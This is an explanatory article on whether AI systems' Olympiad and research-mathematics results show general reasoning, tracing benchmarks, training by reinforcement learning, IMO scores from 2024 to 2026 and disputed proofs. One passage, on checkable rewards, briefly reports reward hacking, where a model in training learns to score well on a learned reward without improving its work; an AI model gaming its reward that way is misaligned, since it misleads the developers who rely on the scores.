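# Does solving competition mathematics show human-level general reasoning? The evidence, and the forecasts of AGI by 2030

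## What is competition mathematics, and how do AI systems solve it?

In competition mathematics, contestants have limited time to solve short, self-contained problems with known solutions. The best-known competition is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. For years, people said that a machine winning an Olympiad medal would be a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI roughly means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), defines it as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

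AI companies have mentioned competition mathematics and AGI together. When its systems solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind (2024) began the announcement by saying that AGI "with advanced mathematical reasoning" could open new frontiers in science. This implies that a general system would have mathematical skill, but leaves open whether a system without general abilities could have it too.

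We can ask whether a system that solves Olympiad problems is already a general reasoner, and separately whether its success is evidence that a general reasoner is near. The answers can differ, because a program could be helpless outside mathematics and still owe its success to a training method that will work elsewhere within a few years. It could also reason fairly broadly but already be close to the limit of what its method can do. Both answers depend on what the problems demand and on how the systems come to solve them.

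### From word problems to the Olympiad

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Mathematical benchmarks can be roughly ordered by difficulty, and GSM8K is near the easy end. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, introduced this set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person eats six. A bright middle-school student should manage every problem in the set, but the largest language models of 2021 fell far short of that.

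A program marks GSM8K by comparing the model's final number with an answer key, and the key contains mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, but one of the three examples they print has a wrong answer. In that problem, guests have 36 sodas. Three guests drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gets 11, so a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong.

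The MATH set is much harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, again with final answers that a program can compare with a key. They gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18, missing the other two through arithmetic errors. The language models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, far more than anyone could build.

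Some of those problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which AI developers also use as a separate benchmark. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites the best scorers from its easier contests to take the exam. It has 15 questions to be solved in three hours, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess therefore has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the answers are easy to mark. The top scorers go on to a national olympiad, where they must write proofs, and a few of them reach the American IMO team.

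The IMO itself requires full written solutions and has no answer key of this kind. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each. They may bring writing and drawing instruments but no books or calculators. Each problem is marked in whole points up to seven, so a perfect score is 42. The team's leaders and a group of official coordinators assess each script separately against an agreed marking scheme, then meet to settle the score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to two more officials in turn, and then to the jury of all team leaders. At most about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about the top twelfth, and the score needed for it changes from year to year.

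Researchers use these scores as a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for what they want to know. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure problem-solving ability, which they described as analysing a problem, picking good heuristics out of many and chaining them together. The proxy becomes unreliable if the model has already seen the answers. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, and it is a concern for MATH because many of its problems are on a public website. The IMO is better protected because its problems must be new and everyone who knows them must keep them secret until the contest ends. This secrecy protects tests run in the week of the contest, but does little for tests run on the same problems a year later.

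Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Less than four years after the MATH set appeared, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 97.3% on a selection of 500 MATH problems. That model had 671 billion parameters, far fewer than 10³⁵, and the improvement came mostly from changes in training.

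### A problem from the 2026 Olympiad

Problem 1 in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026) gives a fair idea of what a contestant has to do. A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers, all greater than 1. In one move, a player picks two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, from different places on the board and replaces them with gcd(m, n), their greatest common divisor, and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n), their least common multiple divided by that divisor. The player keeps making moves for as long as possible. The contestant must prove that the board always ends with exactly one number M greater than 1, and that M does not depend on the player's choices.

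If the board has only 12 and 18, their greatest common divisor is 6 and their least common multiple is 36, so the move leaves 6 and 36/6 = 6. The next move turns these into 6 and 6/6 = 1, and the game ends with M = 6. With three numbers, the player can choose which pair to replace. From 4, 6 and 9, he might start by replacing 4 and 9 with 1 and 36. He then turns 36 and 6 into 6 and 6, and finishes with 6. If he starts with 4 and 6 instead, he gets 2 and 6 beside the 9, but he still finishes with 6.

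*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) proves that the game must end by tracking the product of all the numbers on the board. Each move replaces two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, with two numbers whose product is lcm(m, n), which equals m × n divided by their greatest common divisor. If m and n have a common factor greater than 1, the product of the board falls. Otherwise the product is unchanged, but one of the two numbers becomes a 1, which stays on the board because moves only use numbers greater than 1. The product is a positive whole number, so it can fall only finitely many times, and the board has only 2026 places for 1s, so the moves must end. At least one number greater than 1 always remains, because the two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is greater than 1.

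We can show that M is always the same by writing each number as a product of primes and following one prime at a time. For example, the prime 2 has exponent 2 in 12 = 2² × 3 and exponent 1 in 18 = 2 × 3². If a prime has exponents x and y in the two chosen numbers, with x no larger than y, then it has exponent x in their greatest common divisor and y in their least common multiple, so after the move the exponents are x and y − x. Any whole number that divides both x and y also divides y − x, and any that divides both x and y − x also divides y, so gcd(x, y − x) = gcd(x, y). The greatest common divisor of that prime's exponents across the whole board therefore never changes.

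At the end, every number except M is 1, so a prime's exponent is 0 in all of them, and the unchanging greatest common divisor of its exponents equals its exponent in M. The starting numbers therefore determine M, whatever moves are made. For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and those of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have greatest common divisor 1, so M = 2 × 3 = 6. If the starting numbers were 16 = 2⁴ and 64 = 2⁶, M would be 2² = 4, because gcd(4, 6) = 2.

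The proof needs only school mathematics and fits in a few lines. The hard part is thinking to look at the exponents and their common divisor. A solver who tries small boards will soon believe the claim, but will earn few marks without proving it. The problem also has no final number for a program to look up.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Most current systems start as language models. In pretraining, a network with billions of parameters predicts the next fragment of text, called a token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters after each error. The model underlying DeepSeek-R1 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and computer code. After pretraining, a model can produce text that looks like a solution and is sometimes right.

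The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check. Guo and colleagues tried it in nearly pure form on a model they called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its final answer in a fixed place. A simple rule compared only the final answer with the correct one. No person showed the model how to reason during this stage.

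Each attempt's score was then its reward minus the average reward of the 16 attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1 while twelve are wrong and earn 0. (The real scheme also rewards correct formatting, which makes no difference here.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training procedure makes the attempts with positive scores more probable and the others less so, and limits how much one update can change the model. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the question doesn't contribute to training, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

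After 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers had grown much longer, and it had begun to recheck its steps and try other approaches. It had become a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. It is less clear how much of this skill was new. Guo and colleagues point out that the base model's pretraining data included plenty of worked reasoning, some of it in answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted online, and that reinforcement learning could select and strengthen good attempts the model already produced.

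### More computing at the time of the test

Test-time compute is the computing power that a model uses while it works on a problem, rather than during training. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used it by having a model write 100 solutions to each word problem and keeping the one that a second model, the verifier, ranked highest. This improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times the size. Beyond 400 solutions, accuracy began to drop, apparently because a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. A simpler method is to have the model answer each question many times and take the most common answer, which raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

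A reasoning model can also use the extra computing for one longer chain of thought. This helps only if the individual steps are reliable. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a 20-step chain is entirely correct about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Early results fit this pattern. On the easy problems of GSM8K, a small model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without writing out its steps. On the harder MATH problems, Hendrycks and colleagues found that writing out the steps first made 2021 models slightly worse.

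### Formal proof

If only the final number is checked, a model can reach the right answer by a bad argument and still receive the full reward. This check is also no use for Problem 1 above. One remedy is to have another model grade the written proof. The other is formal proof, in which the system writes in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, one of the Google DeepMind systems behind the 2024 result, which takes the formal route. It is modelled on AlphaZero, an earlier program that mastered the board game Go without human examples. AlphaProof practises in Lean, which accepts or rejects a proof as a whole, regardless of how persuasive it sounds. It needs an enormous number of statements to practise on, and people translate mathematics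 into formal language very slowly. The developers automated the translation and produced 80 million statements, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). Contest problems also have to be translated. Before a system can attempt Problem 1 in Lean, a person or program has to define the board, the moves and the claim exactly.

### Why mathematics suits this training

In mathematics, developers can reward a model for correct answers using little time or compute, and the reward is hard to cheat. They can also use the model's solutions as training data. 80,000 Hours describes a cycle in which developers give a model 100,000 problems, keep the attempts that reach the right answer and train the next model on them, which can then solve harder problems.

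Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. Developers can't write a rule that determines whether an essay is good, so they train a second model to imitate human judgements and use its scores as the reward. The model in training may then learn to score well without writing better, a failure known as reward hacking. Guo and colleagues encountered this problem, so they used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final round of training. A check must also be fast. Programmers can test software automatically, but the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and its new model was not much better at such work than its old one.

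A system may be strong at mathematics because mathematics is easy to mark, and a medal is then weak evidence that it can do work that is hard to mark. 80,000 Hours, however, expects some of the skill to carry over. It cites o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that got better at legal reasoning even though OpenAI does not seem to have trained it on law.

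## What have AI systems achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad?

The best AI score at the IMO rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and the full 42 in 2026. The systems worked under different conditions each year, and the markers ranged from IMO officials to other language models, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

Google DeepMind's 2024 result came from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and a geometry program called AlphaGeometry 2. According to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, people translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems then spent up to three days on them, while contestants had nine hours. The systems solved four problems completely and scored 28 points, one short of gold, which began at 29 that year according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*.

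In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used a language model that read the problems in ordinary English and wrote its proofs in prose. Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6, scoring 35 points each, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 human contestants, 72 won gold. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), a blog post by Evan Chen, an American coach who helped mark both contests, reports that 45 contestants tied on 35. The other 27 gold medallists beat both models, and five of them had full marks.

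The IMO's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points in a statement that Google released and the newspaper Dawn carried. Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, as Jiang, Nash and colleagues (2025) noted on a forum for users of Lean, and OpenAI published the proofs. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had intervened.

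The companies' behaviour annoyed some people at the contest. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader complains that an AI company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Staff from another company then brought laptops to a celebration dinner and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. At a committee meeting of the International Olympiad in Informatics (2025) that month, a member warned colleagues about the backlash and named a lack of transparency as one of its main causes.

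### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July. Within a week of the exam, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media company known in English as RedNote, each announced that its model had scored 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies had to submit solutions by a deadline and received the problems only after the contestants had sat the papers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, reports that the organisers marked Huawei's solutions too. Neither newspaper quotes an IMO official, so the evidence for official marking comes from the companies themselves.

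Other perfect scores came from outside the official process. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a more careful test. The model had no tools and wrote four independent proofs for each of the six problems. Three language models, two of them Anthropic's, marked every proof using a scheme that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against public solutions. A proof passed only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each seven out of seven. Opus 5 therefore has a full score from human markers, although Anthropic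 arranged the marking.

Scores marked only by models are less reliable. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools, reports running eight models on the same problems. Two models marked the proofs without being told which model wrote them, and a third settled disagreements. Cline kept each model's best score on each problem over several attempts, which should inflate the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only 35, compared with 42 in Das's test. The lower score could be due to stricter marking, different instructions or luck.

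Seven of the 666 human contestants (about 1%) had full marks, and the median contestant scored 16. On points alone, the best models now match the best few students in the world. In his blog post on the 2025 contest, Chen called such medal comparisons more distracting than helpful and advised interested readers to work through the problems and solutions instead.

### How hard were the problems that the models solved?

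Chen has also rated the difficulty of every IMO problem since 2000. His *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) runs from 0 to 60 in steps of five. A problem rated 25 is of medium difficulty, and members of the strongest teams could conceivably struggle with it. No country should expect its whole team to get full marks on a problem rated 40. About five students or fewer solve a problem rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". The research organisation Epoch AI used these ratings in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

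| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: Chen's rating | 5 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| 2024: Google DeepMind | solved | solved | failed | solved | failed | solved |
| 2025: Chen's rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| 2025: OpenAI and Google DeepMind | solved | solved | solved | solved | solved | failed |

An Olympiad paper usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. The 2025 paper had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000, and a sixth rated 50. The models solved the five easier problems but not the sixth, so their limit could have been anywhere between medium and extremely hard. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so the 2025 result did not show that language models had caught up with it.

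Public models were also close to this level before the contest. In May 2025, Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's American olympiad, the USAMO. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals gave little information about new abilities, and blames bad luck in the choice of problems.

The argument depends heavily on the ratings of one person, Chen, who tells readers not to take them seriously. But a blogger quoted by the Hacker News commenter quietbritishjim (2026) found the same pattern in the contestants' official scores, with Problem 3 of 2025 the easiest third problem since 2000. Chen's own experience also fits. He wrote out a full solution to that problem within an hour, though he normally counts himself lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within four and a half hours.

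Problem 3 was easy for its position in the exam because the obvious approach works. It concerns functions that satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of positive whole numbers. A solver can learn a great deal about these functions by substituting particular numbers, and substituting primes is the key step. The models' proofs use the same approach as the human ones.

The three problems that the systems failed to solve in 2024 and 2025 were all in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. In one of them, Problem 5 of 2024, the solver must find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters. Chen rates it five points easier than the algebra problem that AlphaProof solved.

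### A short geometric step and a long algebraic one

The problems that are hard for models can also differ from those that are hard for people. Problem 1 of 2025 starts with a triangle of dots, n along each side, where n is at least 3. The solver must cover all the dots with n different lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the question is how many of the lines can be sunny.

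The key is that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, so it isn't sunny. The edge of the triangle has 3n − 3 dots, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge dots. For n = 4, that is 8 dots out of 9, and the shortfall grows as n increases.

If we remove that line and its dots, we get the same puzzle with n − 1 dots along each side, n − 1 lines, and as many sunny lines as before. We can repeat this until n = 3, which leaves six dots and three lines. Trying the cases shows that 0, 1 or 3 can be sunny, but never 2. Adding the sides back one at a time extends each of these arrangements to any larger n, so the possible numbers of sunny lines are always 0, 1 and 3.

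Chen's solution reduces the problem from n to n − 1 in one sentence, because a person can see that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle. Epoch AI found that the OpenAI and Google models proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra. It suspects that the models lack spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to compensate. No public model in the tests it reviewed solved this problem, the easiest on the exam for people, though one consistently solved Problem 3, which was supposedly much harder.

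The algebraic proofs are valid and earned full marks, so they aren't evidence that the 2025 models can't reason. But they make it harder to infer other abilities from the models' scores. If a student can solve Problem 3, we can be fairly sure that she can also solve Problem 1 and many other puzzles that require visualization. The models' scores don't support the same assumption.

### Reliability

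Epoch AI does credit the gold-medal models with one advance, which is that each produced five proofs without logical gaps while submitting only one solution per problem. The best public model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse on the same problems, even though the testers had it write 32 drafts for every attempt and choose the best by judging them in a knockout tournament. The best of its four attempts solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5.

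Reliability matters across the problems of a contest, as it does across the steps of a proof. If a model's success rate on each of five problems rises from 50% to 95%, its chance of solving all five rises from about 3% to 77%.

Reliable proofs are also some evidence of ability outside mathematics. No program can check a proof written in ordinary prose, though experts largely agree on what makes one valid. Much other work is hard to check by machine but easy for an expert to recognise as good, and Epoch AI thinks the result matters for such work too. The result partly answers the worry that models are good at mathematics only because a computer can mark the answers, although the standards for prose proofs are still much firmer than those for a legal opinion or a business plan.

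The 2026 results point to further gains. If Opus 5 had a 90% chance of getting each proof right, it would get all 24 right only about 8% of the time. This calculation assumes that the AI markers were right about the 18 proofs that no human expert marked.

### What the 2026 problems add

The 2026 paper had more hard problems than the 2025 paper. Chen's notes on it give solutions but no difficulty ratings, so contestants' scores are used here as a rough guide to difficulty. The gold-medal cutoff fell from 35 to 29. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that all six members of the British team, which came equal eighth out of 117, got full marks on Problems 1 and 4, and five got full marks on Problem 5. Only two solved Problem 2, and only Alex Chui solved Problems 3 and 6. Cline's median scores for all contestants show the same split, with 7 on Problems 1 and 4 but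 0 on Problems 3 and 6.

In Problem 3, two players divide a stick. The first player marks up to n points on it, and the second then marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, starting with the first player. The contestant must find the largest share that the first player can guarantee. With one mark each, the first player should divide the stick in the ratio 1 : 2. The second player's best reply is to halve the longer piece, which leaves three equal pieces, and the first player takes two of them. With n marks each, the first player should use the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ, which guarantees a share of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

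The hard part is proving that no other division does better. Chen lists one natural plan for the second player as a common failed approach. The plan is to keep cutting the longest piece, either in half or so that one part matches the second-longest piece. Chen gives a stick with five pieces on which all 32 ways of following this plan leave the first player with too much. The obvious approach was enough for Problem 3 of 2025, but a model with full marks in 2026 had to find something better, in combinatorics, where earlier systems had failed.

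Full marks on this paper are thus stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the 2025 gold medals were. But several models scored 41 or 42 out of 42, so the contest is now close to saturation.

### Contamination and the marking of proofs

The models are unlikely to have memorised the 2026 solutions, since the problems were secret until July and Opus 5's knowledge ends in May. A model with web access could still have looked up the answers, because Chen posted full solutions on 17 July. Anthropic prevented this by giving Opus 5 no tools. Cline gave its models only a tool for submitting solutions and searched their logs for signs of web browsing.

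Even a new problem that is kept secret can resemble an old one. Chen quotes the veteran coach Arthur Engel, who observed that a problem can go from impossible to trivial for a student who has solved a related one in training. Human contestants benefit from having seen related problems too, but a language model may have read far more old problems than any student.

Marking was the more serious difficulty in early 2025, when models that did well on questions with numerical answers still wrote poor proofs. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released contests to avoid contamination, found that the best model scored below 25% on the written proofs of the 2025 USAMO. On that summer's IMO, the public models it tested still scored below 40%. By then some of the mistakes were minor errors of logic, and the testers expected quick improvement, which followed.

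A marker has to read very closely to catch such faults. When Chen marked Problem 3 in 2025, it mattered whether a student had proved a statement for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes. The marking scheme was so strict that he had to call over a senior colleague several times to confirm it to team leaders. A model that marks proofs can miss such a slip, which is a good reason to give more weight to the six Opus 5 proofs that human experts read than to the 18 that they didn't.

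### The claim of a general-purpose method

OpenAI described its 2025 model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not built for the contest. If this is right, the medal is better evidence of general reasoning than AlphaProof's result, since AlphaProof could only prove formal statements. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that both companies described their methods as more general than those of 2024. However, Google had given its model past solutions and hints on how to approach IMO problems. Neither company had released its model when it announced its result, so outsiders could not test the models on other work.

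The claim was easier to believe by 2026. Opus 5, Anthropic's commercial model for programming and office work, scored 42 points when given the problem statements and a plain instruction to write a rigorous proof. In Cline's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, and its best run cost 12 cents. Cline says that DeepSeek did not train the model specifically for Olympiad problems, but gives no source for this.

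A general-purpose model's Olympiad score may still result from heavy training on mathematics. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was contest mathematics.

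## Did success in competitions lead to results in research mathematics?

An Olympiad contestant knows that every problem can be solved with school mathematics in an hour or two. A researcher has to choose her own question, and the statement she is trying to prove may be false, or its proof may need a concept that nobody has thought of yet. A sceptic could therefore accept every AI medal and still deny that the systems were close to doing research, and in late 2025 most of the evidence supported that view.

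The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed.

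Soon afterwards, Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős Problem 124 in six hours, and a proof checker accepted the result. Bloom called this impressive but, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, pointed out that the problem has two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which was about as hard as a contest problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, explained that this version was easier because Erdős had left out a hypothesis in two of his three papers on the problem, and without it the claim follows from a known theorem. Experts had overlooked this for years.

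Some better evidence came from the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt, who reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without help, using techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry. But other mathematicians had not yet reviewed the proof when The Decoder published *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 podcast interview, Patel objects that reinforcement learning relies on quick checks, which good ideas sometimes fail. Copernicus was right that the planets go round the sun, but his circular orbits gave less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's system, so a rule that rewarded accuracy would have rejected his theory. Patel thinks the theory survived because of a kind of judgement that nobody can yet describe, let alone turn into a reward. Tao said in the interview that AI made papers richer and broader, but not deeper.

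### Research-level problems with and without known answers

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath falls between contests and research. Mathematicians wrote the problems in its hardest group, Tier 4, to be as demanding as research, but each has a known answer that a program can check. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4. By September 2026, the tier was saturated. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates, so the results are not strictly comparable, but mistakes in the original problems are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

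This result undermines the claim that AI systems can only handle conceptually simple problems. It doesn't show whether they can solve problems whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI also ran systems on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget, and the best one solved two. This low score is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 68 anyone could solve, and the test doesn't show what more computing would achieve.

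### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of density 1, with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and an outside force f, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇·u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a speck of fluid as it moves. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid never compresses. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

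OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, reports a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. Anyone can invent a flow that develops a singularity, put it into the equation and calculate the force that would produce it. But that force normally becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. The terms describing its motion become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth, and the total energy stays finite.

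OpenAI ran many copies of an unreleased model as agents that worked in parallel and sent each other messages. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result, and later used its Codex software to pass useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

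People therefore picked the problem, noticed which work looked promising and redirected the agents. According to OpenAI, the mathematics in the later prompts came from the agents' own results.

The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and their proof draws heavily on the work of two mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most researchers in the area relied on computer simulations, the pair combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force wasn't smooth. The AI systems seem to have managed the remaining step of making it smooth. Charles Fefferman,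 who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

### The dispute over credit

OpenAI started its project after hearing a rumour about Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. By 22 August the pair had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, found with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI finished its work with a single prompt after information about the pair's method reached the company.

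Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute also affects how much we can learn about the model from the proof. If the model had learned the method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's sessions, that would be something like contamination.

OpenAI denies that it looked at Buckmaster and Alpöge's data, and says the two Euler proofs differ significantly. It concedes it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. But they had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so as far as anyone has reported, there was no complete solution to copy.

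### What a check in Lean establishes

OpenAI published a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and another in Lean. A successful Lean check doesn't show that the prose proof is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

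Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proofs. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and reaches its weaker bound by a different calculation. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. So the code is good evidence that OpenAI's agents solved the problem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it themselves.

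### Hundreds of results in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company turned to open problems because its models had saturated its existing mathematical benchmarks. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, on average.

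The release is useful evidence because it gives some idea of how often the model failed. A company that announces one famous proof may have tried a hundred other problems without mentioning them. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9%. That is higher than the 3% in Epoch AI's Erdős run, but the problems and budgets were different.

*New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes a line from the prompt that tells the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem is "open". This gives the model the same assurance contestants have that a solution exists. But OpenAI could not know whether one existed, and the model still solved hundreds of problems. If most of the proofs are correct, the objection that AI systems can only solve problems already known to be solvable no longer holds.

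Mathematicians have checked the collection unevenly. According to therandomarchivist's *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*, about 42% of the principal results have formal proofs, though this figure comes from a personal newsletter. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and it soon withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proof. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the formal proofs and found them internally consistent, but this doesn't establish that each one proves the theorem given in its title. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noted that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the formal proofs.

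The solutions are often poorly written. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

Some of the results would still be major achievements for any mathematician. One concerns the Riemann zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers s. The values of s where it equals zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these values, apart from a well-understood set at negative even numbers, have real part exactly ½.

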